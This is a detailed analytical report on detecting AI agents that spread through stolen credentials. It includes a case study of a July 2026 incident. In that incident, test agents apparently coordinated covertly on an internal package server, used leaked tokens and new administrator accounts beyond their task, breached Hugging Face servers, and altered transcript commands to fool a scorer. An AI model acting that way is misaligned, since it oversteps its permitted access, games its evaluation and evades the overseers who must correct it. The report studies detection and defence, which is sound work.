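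The agents managed the scanning for vulnerable systems. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, explains that they also fixed errors and switched between network addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. A check for unfamiliar or disreputable networks would have been less useful here, as would a limit on activity per address.

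CyberInsider emphasizes that the techniques were not new, but that the attackers used them faster and with less human help. Google had not seen attackers run a fully autonomous process for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws against real targets. A person chose the goal and started the campaign, and the accounts describe agents stealing credentials but not using them to copy themselves, so the case isn't an example of agents spreading on their own.

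That distinction matters for detection because the company that issued a stolen key may have no record of the theft if the agents read the key from a file on a badly protected server. Its first chance to notice comes when somebody tests or uses the key. Thieves seem to test keys in bulk. Google also found an exposed server running a platform called "Recon", which, according to CyberInsider, could sort and test a collection of over 23,800 stolen secrets, some of them for cloud platforms and AI services. If one machine tests keys from hundreds of unrelated customers, the issuer has a good opportunity to link those keys before anyone exploits them. An attacker who rotates IP addresses makes this harder, and one who tests each key only when needed might avoid it.

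The haul is another sudden jump that a detector designed to spot steady growth can miss. Going from one credential to 2,000 in six hours would require doubling about every 33 minutes, but these agents probably worked through a list of targets rather than using each stolen key to find the next.

Google has since described more such cases in *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026), which gives advice on recent, highly automated intrusions that used agentic frameworks. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, expects criminals to move toward attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

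Detection is usually slow enough to make this fear reasonable. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that the Google-owned company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14.

| Event | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One criminal group hands access to another, 2025 | Median of 22 seconds | Mandiant |
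| Agents plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials | Under 6 hours | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Hijackers try half of the decoy passwords | Within 7 hours | Bursztein and colleagues |
| Resellers test exposed AI servers after public scanning | 2–8 hours on average | Cohen and Fogel |
| Somebody detects an intrusion, 2025 | Median of 14 days | Mandiant |
| Somebody detects espionage or a North Korean IT worker, 2025 | Median of 122 days | Mandiant |

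Fourteen days is 56 times as long as the six-hour campaign. For the agent that doubles every 12 hours, an alert on day 14 would come nine days after containment had failed.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders. Companies are unlikely to call in Mandiant for an intrusion that they stopped in ten minutes, and a growing share of its cases involve spies, who take great care to stay hidden. A fast-growing agent would probably be easier to notice. On the other hand, victims had help that they might not get with an agent. They detected the intrusion themselves in only 52% of cases. An outside organization told them in 34%. In the other 14%, the attackers told them, often because they wanted a ransom, but a spreading agent has no obvious reason to announce itself.

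Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, since a minor intrusion can become a major one within seconds of the first access. For credentials, this would mean investigating the early signs that GuardDuty rates as low severity by default, such as a key that suddenly starts listing its own permissions. Security teams give these alerts low priority because ordinary software also triggers them.

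## How many alerts would be false when ordinary agents behave the same way?

Whether a security team can afford to chase every early alert depends largely on how rare spreading agents are. Suppose an API provider has 10 million active credentials, and spreading agents hold 100 of them. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. One round of checks then produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The precision, which is the share of flagged credentials that a spreading agent really holds, is:

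precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

At ten minutes per alert, the team would need about 1,700 hours to check them all, or a week's work for 42 people. They would spend more than 99% of that time on harmless customers.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works out this base-rate problem for computer security. Its hypothetical example is a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

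Catching more intrusions barely changes this. If Axelsson's detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of true alarms would fall only from two thirds to 58%. Likewise, the provider's detector would have a precision of just 1% if it caught all 100 credentials. The false positive rate matters far more:

| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
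| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 111,000 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 90 | 90% |

For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could therefore wrongly flag no more than about one harmless credential in 111,000. With the three overlapping signals, which have a combined likelihood ratio of 12, about one alert in 8,300 would be true.

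The figure of 100 credentials is a guess, and the real number at any provider may well be zero. If it were ten, the false positive rate would have to be ten times lower to keep the same precision.

A company that checks credentials hourly to gain lead time needs a lower false positive rate per check to meet the target than one that checks weekly. Suppose the detector checks every credential each hour, with a false positive rate of 0.1% per check. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2.4% of harmless credentials in a day, or 240,000. In practice the total would be lower because it would often flag the same credentials again, but hourly checks would still produce more false alerts than weekly checks with the same error rate.

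Axelsson also expected that low precision would lead security officers to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He compared this to burglar alarms, which are easier to get past in the daytime because the staff are used to false alarms.

### What ordinary agents do to the false positive rate

Authorized agents run day and night, often from a cloud platform's addresses and with many copies in parallel. Any of these behaviors would once have been unusual for a developer's key. Suppose 2% of the provider's credentials belong to such agents, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those but still only 0.1% of the rest. The agents would add about 10,000 false alerts, which would halve the precision.

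There is already some evidence of this from people's computers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, covers seven days of June data from the security company's Windows software. It counts the machines on which a coding agent, such as Claude Code, Cursor or Codex, set off a rule meant for attackers. Among the rules that block an action, those against credential theft made up 56.2% of the hits, and those against running programs in suspicious ways 28.8%.

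The credential rule with the most hits detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved credentials. In one case, Claude Code was controlling a browser through a popular add-on, which decrypted the data to automate the session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but still thinks blocking it was correct. In another case, Claude closed the user's browser, ran a script that read its stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows.

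Harmless agents also kept trying after a refusal. Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When Sophos blocked the download, the agent tried several variations and then switched to another tool, which Sophos also blocked. Such switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, so a burst of refused requests is weaker evidence than it was a few years ago.

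These percentages show the mix of alerts but not how often a coding agent triggers one, so they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and says the shift is not large yet. The records also come from the computers themselves, while a cloud platform would see only what the agent did with any credential after picking it up.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, ran a more controlled test in November to see whether a company could find unapproved agents on its Windows machines. They ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads on one workstation, and repeated the test five times. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as three of the agents but connected to an ordinary service, such as a software library, instead of a model.

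They tried two simple behavioral rules. The narrower rule flagged any interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python) that held a secure web connection and had started a command line. The broader rule flagged any program that did both. Each rule flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including all three twins and the installation of an ordinary software package. The narrower rule caught nine of the 12 agents, and the broader rule caught ten. On the workstation, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

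The rules' precision was 69% and 71%, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 40% to 90%. These figures are a poor guide to precision in real use, and even the wide intervals are too high, because more than half of the programs in the comparison were agents. With the same error rates, but only 100 bad credentials among 10 million, precision would fall below 0.002%. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the researchers designed a third of the harmless workloads to be as confusing as possible.

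Canale and Soulis also built a detector that checks whether the remote service is a known model service. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and found all 12 agents in most of the standard runs. But they had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, and zero false alerts in nine workloads is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 28%. By the same calculation, a company would have to check about 333,000 harmless credentials without a false alert to be 95% sure of a rate below 1 in 111,000, and only a large provider or cloud platform has that many credentials.

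An API provider can't copy their solution, because all its callers are talking to a model. Canale and Soulis argue that the important question is whether somebody authorized the tool, and that you can't tell this from its behavior. The same is true of credentials. When the usage records are identical, as in the "report-writer" example, a detector must flag either both the approved job and the spreading agent or neither.

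### Checking alerts before acting on them

A company can require several weak signals before it raises an alert. For example, listing the available models and calling one are each common, but Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* fires only if one long-lived key does both in that order within 15 minutes.

Suppose a second check confirms 80% of the provider's true alerts but only 2% of its false ones. That leaves 72 true alerts and 200 false ones, and precision rises from 0.9% to 26%. The improvement is large because spreading agents make up a much higher share of the 10,090 flagged credentials than of the original 10 million. But one harmless event can still trigger both checks. For example, a developer setting up an agent could easily list the models and then try one.

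*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) points out that a company wastes money if it acts on every signal, but gets no use from its detector if it ignores them all. It proposes waiting-time policies to decide when to respond. Waiting for more evidence is riskier when the threat can grow in the meantime. If the number of credentials an agent holds doubles every two hours, it quadruples during a four-hour wait.

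A customer could declare a baseline to the provider in advance for each service account, including which networks it should use, its maximum number of sessions and whether it may create other credentials. The detector would then look for departures from that baseline. The engineers who moved "report-writer" to a cheaper supplier would not have triggered an alert if they had updated the baseline first.

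If declarations explained 95% of the provider's 10,000 false alerts, and ten of the 90 true ones disappeared because those agents stayed within the declared limits, about 14% of the remaining alerts would be true. I doubt that most customers would declare limits tight enough to achieve this, because generous limits keep their work from being interrupted. Declarations also go out of date. Canale and Soulis's detector once reported a tool that wasn't installed, because another product had started using that tool's settings folder. An agent with administrator rights could also raise its own limits, so any change to them should require a credential that no agent holds.

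Exempting approved agents by name from proliferation alerts would be a mistake, because the exemption would also cover every copy of those agents, including unwanted ones. Sophos expects companies to adjust some rules for known, harmless agents and to leave others in place because the activity is risky whoever starts it. That approach makes sense for coding agents that set off old malware rules.

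**Automatic checks.** A person can clear a false alert with a phone code, and software needs an equivalent. A provider could ask the caller to get a new token from the identity system. A machine that already renews its tokens would do this within seconds, while a thief who had copied only the current token would fail. However, the check would not catch an agent running on the legitimate machine, and it would not work for plain API keys, which have no token to renew. For those keys, the provider could message the owner to ask whether the activity is theirs. Canale and Soulis's tool similarly shows the user a notice to acknowledge and blocks nothing.

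### Decoy credentials

Decoy credentials mostly avoid the base-rate problem. A decoy is a key that looks valid, which a company plants where an intruder might find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so *PHANTOM* (2026) treats any use as an unambiguous violation. Because there are almost no false alerts, a large share of alerts can be real even if intruders are very rare.

Several companies have planted keys in public places to see how quickly someone tries to use them. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the fastest times from an experiment by Cybenari. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes putting working AWS keys in 75 private code repositories and making each repository public for one minute to 12 hours. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar test by the security company Entro.

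| Where the key was | Fastest use | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Under 60 seconds | ThreatDown |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 119 seconds | ThreatDown |
| GitHub | 127 seconds | ThreatDown |
| Private repositories made public | 6 minutes | Codatus |
| GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 9 minutes (17 on average) | Cabra |
| Pastebin | 50 minutes | ThreatDown |
| A web server | 47 hours | ThreatDown |
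| DockerHub (packaged programs) | 6.9 days | ThreatDown |

Someone who uses a publicly exposed key soon after it appears may not be a thief. Of the 139 requests outsiders made with Codatus's keys, 126 came from one operation that was checking whether a key worked, and eight came from a machine running a well-known secret scanner. Only the other five, all from one machine, went further and listed the account's servers and databases. A diary published by the SANS Internet Storm Center describes a similar test on GitHub, in which almost all the attempts came from one company. The diary warns that whoever picks up a key may be a security company, a researcher or an attacker.

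A decoy inside a private system is much better evidence, because whoever uses it must have been able to read that system. But its use doesn't show whether the intruder is an agent, since a person, a simple script and an agent can all send the same request with the same key. A quick attempt doesn't identify an agent either, because ordinary scripts already try keys within minutes.

The intruder's next requests may reveal more about its purpose. Cabra describes one thief who began by looking up how much the account was spending, probably to judge its value. SC Media reports that in another experiment, by the security company Permiso, attackers tried a planted key within minutes but began using the models heavily only about 40 days later. In that case, a company alerted by the first use would have had plenty of time to revoke the key before the heavy use began.

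More elaborate decoys can identify the software behind an attack. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that make an intruder reveal information about itself before it can proceed. One requires a written explanation with each request, because models differ in how they write. It also delays a response to measure how long the agent's harness waits. The researchers identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. But they assumed the attacker was an agent, and an authorized agent could have the same model and harness. Their method would be more useful for linking hits on different decoys than for deciding whether an agent is spreading.

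*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether agents fall for decoys, using small models on a mock service with a leaked key. When decoys were placed beside the real leak, the agent ignored them and stole the records in six requests. After Ghifiardi replaced the leak with a decoy key, a different agent used the decoy and lost its access in 19 of 20 sessions. The instructions told the agent where to look, so a company would probably see a lower rate. Removing the leak without adding a decoy also prevented the theft in all 20 sessions, so the decoy added a warning but no measurable protection.

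In a later run, a legitimate agent also used the decoy. It had the correct key in its instructions but used the "leaked" one it found instead, and lost its access. This is one case with a small model, but it undermines the idea that only intruders use decoys. Ghifiardi recommends treating a hit as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a short, reversible measure, such as the 15-minute block he used.

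A spreading agent also has to find a decoy before it can trigger one. If one in ten of the credentials it finds is a decoy, and it picks among them at random, it has an 81% chance of using at least one decoy in its first 16 attempts. If only one in 50 is a decoy, the chance is 28%. An agent that recognizes decoys would be less likely to use one. *PHANTOM* warns that keys made from a template often lack the names and habits of their supposed owner. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the warning signs, compared with 19% without the list.

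### The cost of cutting off the wrong customer

On 19 May 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that Google restored access ten minutes after Railway's engineers found the cause, but the outage lasted about eight hours because the disks, machines and network had to recover separately. Even customers whose software ran outside Google Cloud went offline, because Railway kept the information needed to reach them there. The suspension then set off a second automatic defense when GitHub began limiting Railway's requests because so many were arriving at once.

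According to InfoQ (2026), Google gave no public explanation for the suspension, and at least one of Railway's customers made an emergency move to another cloud platform. Nothing suggests that Google was looking for a spreading agent, and revoking one key would usually do less damage than suspending a whole account. But the case shows that a company can correct a mistake within minutes and still leave its customer with hours of repairs.

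Anthropic's figures show roughly how often a provider reverses its bans, although they cover bans for any reason. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives Anthropic's totals as 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Bans rose about eightfold between the two periods and reversals about 25-fold, to 0.4% of bans. The share of wrong bans is probably higher, since some people with a good case never appeal.

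Correct bans also cost the provider money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that rule-breaking customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Besides having a good reason to avoid harming honest customers, a provider therefore has a financial reason to set its thresholds too high.

The precision a company needs depends on what it does with an alert. With 10,000 false alerts for every 90 true ones, a company that revokes every flagged credential cuts off about 111 harmless customers for each spreading credential it stops. If a wrongful revocation costs a customer $5,000 on average, the false alerts do $50 million of damage. If the company only pauses each credential for 15 minutes, and a wrongful pause costs $20 on average, the damage is $200,000. Both costs are assumptions, and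 a pause at the wrong moment could cost far more. A detector that is much too imprecise for automatic revocation may therefore be good enough for a pause.

AWS already uses a partial response to leaked keys. When GitHub reported Codatus's planted keys, AWS removed their most dangerous permissions and left the rest in place. This took between 4.5 and 9 hours, but the first outsider needed only six minutes.

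A company that suspects an agent is spreading could also let existing work continue and refuse only new keys, new machines and any sessions beyond the current number until the owner replies. An approved overnight job would run more slowly but still finish, while a spreading agent would have to find another way to grow.

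## Did credential records give early warning in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

Credential records existed at almost every stage of this incident, but nobody used them in time to protect Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI's first reported alert about unusual identity activity came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Some earlier records contained signals that a detector could have used, but those signals are much easier to spot now that investigators know what the agents were doing.

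### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the test in closed environments without direct internet access. It also switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Many agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat.

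The agents found each other through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They left notes there for one another, using it as a message board without OpenAI's approval. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

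The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was solutions to two security tests, according to extracts from Hugging Face's own timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

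Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. That was too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so OpenAI is the main source on its own alerts and missed chances.

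### Who held a record at each stage

The companies have published few of the log entries, so the third and fourth columns are partly inferred from which service had to check each credential.

| When (UTC) | What the agents did | Who held a record | What was unusual | Response at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Used exposed tokens of Hugging Face users | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Strangers' tokens in requests from OpenAI's agents | A team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access, but the work continued |
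| 26 June | Created two administrator accounts on the package server | OpenAI | New administrators that nobody had authorized | None for nine days |
| 9 July | Used an exposed login at "Organization 1", which OpenAI doesn't name | Organization 1 | A new caller adding files to a user's account | None reported |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens | Hugging Face | One caller testing many users' tokens | None reported |
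| 11–13 July | Used credentials taken from Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face | Internal credentials in unfamiliar places | Hugging Face linked its alerts and cut off access on 13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Made identity-related calls with the package server's roles | OpenAI | Calls that the monitoring tool found unusual for those roles | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

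### Six weeks before the attack

The first known use of somebody else's token was on 13 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and searched Hugging Face with a user's token that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used some of them to write to Hugging Face. In just over an hour, they had taken over two users' accounts and set up a relay (a small program that forwards requests to other sites) on each.

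These agents reached the internet through a gateway that OpenAI controlled. The gateway logged their requests, so OpenAI had a record of its own agents writing to strangers' accounts. This signal was much clearer than most that detectors have to work with, because an agent in a training run has no legitimate reason to present a stranger's token. A fixed rule allowing only credentials issued by OpenAI would probably have caught this activity, if the gateway could inspect the credential in each request.

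Hugging Face had less clear evidence. It would have seen valid tokens used from a new network, which also happens whenever a developer rents a server. The connection between the two accounts was a better clue, because the agents set up the second relay through the first. Hugging Face could have linked the accounts by graphing them, but only if it had been looking for that kind of connection.

A team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the team for neither stopping the work nor telling senior staff. OpenAI acknowledges that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand how significant the board was.

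The May activity happened in an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has found no evidence that it was connected to the July attack. But it was an earlier case of the same behavior, more than six weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

### One credential for many agents

OpenAI had designed its research environment so that many workloads used the same credential for the package server. This credential already allowed the agents to write files, so they could start the first message board without breaking into anything. Their notes would have appeared in the server's log as successful requests from an authorized caller.

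This made most of the usual signals useless. The key was so busy that a few dozen extra agents would hardly change its total traffic, and it had no single normal origin or pattern of use to compare them with. An investigator who found a suspicious request would know which credential it used but would need other logs to identify the agent responsible.

The message board was more useful than the shared credential for identifying which agent did what, because the agents gave themselves names and used them to address one another. From the text of the messages, Wijk and colleagues could trace the discovery of the July tokens to an agent called 38148c. The usage records did not contain that information.

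The agents left a more distinctive record on 26 June. They gained administrator access to the package server at 20:15 and created two administrator accounts within the next 22 minutes. Few people need to create administrator accounts on such a server, so a rule that flagged every new account of this kind would have produced few false alerts. OpenAI reports no alert about these two accounts.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert the next day after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. A port sweep is a network signal, so the alert doesn't count as a success for credential monitoring. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

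OpenAI doesn't explain that advice in detail. One plausible reason for it is that the agents were taking a test in which they were supposed to attack systems, so a port sweep looked close to normal. Approved agents cause the same difficulty elsewhere, but it was extreme here because the approved work was itself hacking.

The run continued until the agents' activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorized. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, nine days after the agents had created the first account. Staff found the account record because of the outage, but they could have found it on the first evening.

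The revocation did not keep agents off the internet. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July without giving new workloads the shared credential, and agents reached the internet again less than two days later. OpenAI's timeline then mentions anonymous access, including anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. If removing the shared credential left some callers with no identity, it may have made attribution even harder. Giving each agent its own credential would have avoided that.

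### The last chances before the breach

At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent shared 14 Hugging Face tokens on the message board. It had found them in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself and checked that the accounts they belonged to allowed writing. The time available to respond depends on what counts as the breach:

- **First leak of server data:** 04:38 on 11 July, 19 hours later
- **First commands on a server:** 16:07 on 11 July, 30 hours later

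Either interval would have been long enough to cancel 14 tokens. Hugging Face checks its users' tokens, so it probably had a record of one caller testing several people's tokens. Wijk and colleagues add that over the rest of the day, agents tried to create accounts and requested access to private datasets, which would have left further records.

This alert would still have been hard to recognize. As with Codatus's planted keys, the testing of 14 leaked tokens could have looked like a harmless scanner's. The agents also sent many requests through other companies' services, so the origin of those requests was a less useful clue. An alarm that required 16 linked credentials, as in the earlier lead-time calculation, would not have gone off.

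Volume would not have helped much. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day:

| Day | Recovered actions |
| --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Hugging Face had its best chance to respond on the quietest full day. A detector triggered only by a surge would have raised its alarm on 11 July, when the agents were already getting in.

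Hugging Face had good reason to cancel the tokens regardless of who was testing them, because anyone could read them in the public dataset. It was also unusually well placed to do so, since it both hosted the dataset and issued the tokens. In hindsight, searching its public files for its own tokens would have been simpler than trying to recognize an agent.

Cancelling the exposed tokens would probably have delayed the attack without preventing it. The agents could have looked for other exposed tokens or kept trying to register accounts. But many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended early on 12 July, so a delay of a day might have made a real difference.

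The agents had used another exposed credential even faster. At 18:14 on 9 July, they found a login in a public archive for an account at Organization 1 and first used it 45 minutes later. They then stored files and stolen credentials in the account until 13 July. OpenAI doesn't mention any alert at Organization 1 during those days.

The agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI notes that the application did not require callers to identify themselves, so this step left no credential record to check. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

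### How Hugging Face noticed

Once data began to leak from Hugging Face's servers, there was much less time for each response. Agents posted some of the company's internal credentials on the message board within 26 minutes. They gained administrator access across several of the company's clusters (groups of servers managed together) less than 13 hours after running their first commands on a server.

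They moved mainly by using credentials. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave them administrator access to several clusters because of an old configuration mistake. They also took a key to Hugging Face's private network, meant for automated build systems, and used it to connect from their base on Modal. A simple rule could have covered that case, since a build system's key should not have been used to connect an outside machine.

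In some cases, the agents stole a signing key, which let them make their own valid credentials. Hugging Face's identity system would have no record of issuing these credentials, though the service that accepted them could have a record of their use. A company could look for such credentials by comparing those it has issued with those that callers present, but only if it keeps both records and can match them quickly.

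Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort through security records. The system flagged the attack by correlating several signals, none of which revealed it alone. This supports the case for combining weak evidence. The company doesn't say how many of the signals came from credential use, so the detection is evidence for the value of monitoring in general and only partly for that of credential records.

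It was also late. Citing Hugging Face's later timeline, noze reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but that the company did not raise the severity of the alerts as it should have. As a result, the company did not connect the signals while the agents were gaining access. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' network access by 14:14 on 13 July, about 58 hours after the first leak and 46 hours after the first commands. That is fast compared with the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations, but the agents acted much faster.

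The attack began on a Saturday. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Better detection would have helped little if nobody had seen the alert until Monday.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but it didn't have this complete list during the attack. It rebuilt the list largely from logs it took from the agents' base on Modal while stopping the intrusion, which it then matched with its own logs. The reconstructed timeline therefore makes the attack look much more visible than it was at the time.

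The investigation also showed how hard it can be to find every credential that needs revoking. The agents had disguised much of their data, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face also began replacing its credentials more widely as a precaution, so it didn't have to rely on a complete list.

It first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The company estimated that this reduced days of work to hours.

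### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI's alert at 12:03 on 19 July was the clearest success for credential monitoring in the incident. The company's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by the package server's roles. Such tools are meant to detect this kind of change in how a known credential is used.

But the agents that caused the alert were gaining access to OpenAI's own systems, not attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI considers this activity separate from the earlier attack. One run used a different research model, which found materials that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. The alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack only because its staff kept investigating.

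The alert also came before much of the damage inside OpenAI:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event | Time since alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen more tokens and are reading 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

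The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. The signal came early enough that stopping the runs within two and a half hours would probably have prevented that theft, but the response came too late.

OpenAI has since set faster targets for handling alerts from the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If OpenAI had met these targets on 19 July, staff would have paused the agents at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the theft. This estimate relies on hindsight because it assumes staff would have known which runs to pause.

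In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Counting new administrator accounts would have been one of the easiest ways to see unauthorized growth. OpenAI gives creation times for only a few of the accounts that agents made, so it isn't clear how early that count would have started to rise.

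OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before they knew they were investigating the same attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its data was affected. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was behind the attack.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says that Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

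The match was strong evidence, because two investigations are very unlikely to find the same secret strings by chance. It wasn't quite proof, since unrelated attackers can copy the same exposed token. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found both the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account, which made the connection much more certain. The match helped explain the attack, but it came a week after the attack had ended.

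### Would monitoring the agents' reasoning have been faster?

OpenAI could read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. It estimates that its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come before the agents found the 14 tokens if the breach began with the first leak at 04:38 on 11 July, but it could have come several hours after they found them if the breach began with the first commands.

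Agents' reasoning can reveal their intent, which is a major advantage over credential records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it because they thought it would help their "peers".

OpenAI's estimate deserves some caution because the company expanded this monitoring after the incident and used what it had learned to better recognize the same behavior. It doesn't report how many harmless runs the system would also have flagged. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had already seen the message board on 27 June without stopping the run.

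Agents may also try to mislead a monitor that reads their transcripts. Many were interested in altering the record of their actions, though to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained at least one action in which an agent had made a different command appear in place of the real one. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Either way, an agent that changes its own transcript doesn't change the log of an outside service that received a stolen token.

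Hugging Face couldn't have used OpenAI's method because it had no access to the agents' reasoning. Its main available evidence was credential and network records. OpenAI could use both the reasoning and the records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

### What spread, and what did not

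OpenAI had started all of these agents itself. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, and new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July added many more. The growth from one agent to 1,200 does not show how fast an agent could replicate, because the agents were not copying themselves.

The agents' access and coordination spread during the incident. They gained access to accounts and machines without authorization, so the incident counts as spreading in the broad sense used here. They also ran programs on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new instructions every five seconds. These programs let the agents control the servers remotely, but weren't copies of the model.

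Nothing in OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's disclosure or the main findings of Wijk and colleagues describes a copy of either model running outside OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't state outright that no copy exists, but it afterwards locked down the research models' weights and moved them to restricted storage.

The agents still depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. It could not have stopped an agent with a self-hosted model this way. The case therefore tests whether companies can notice agents misusing credentials, but not whether they can stop an agent that has left its developer's control.

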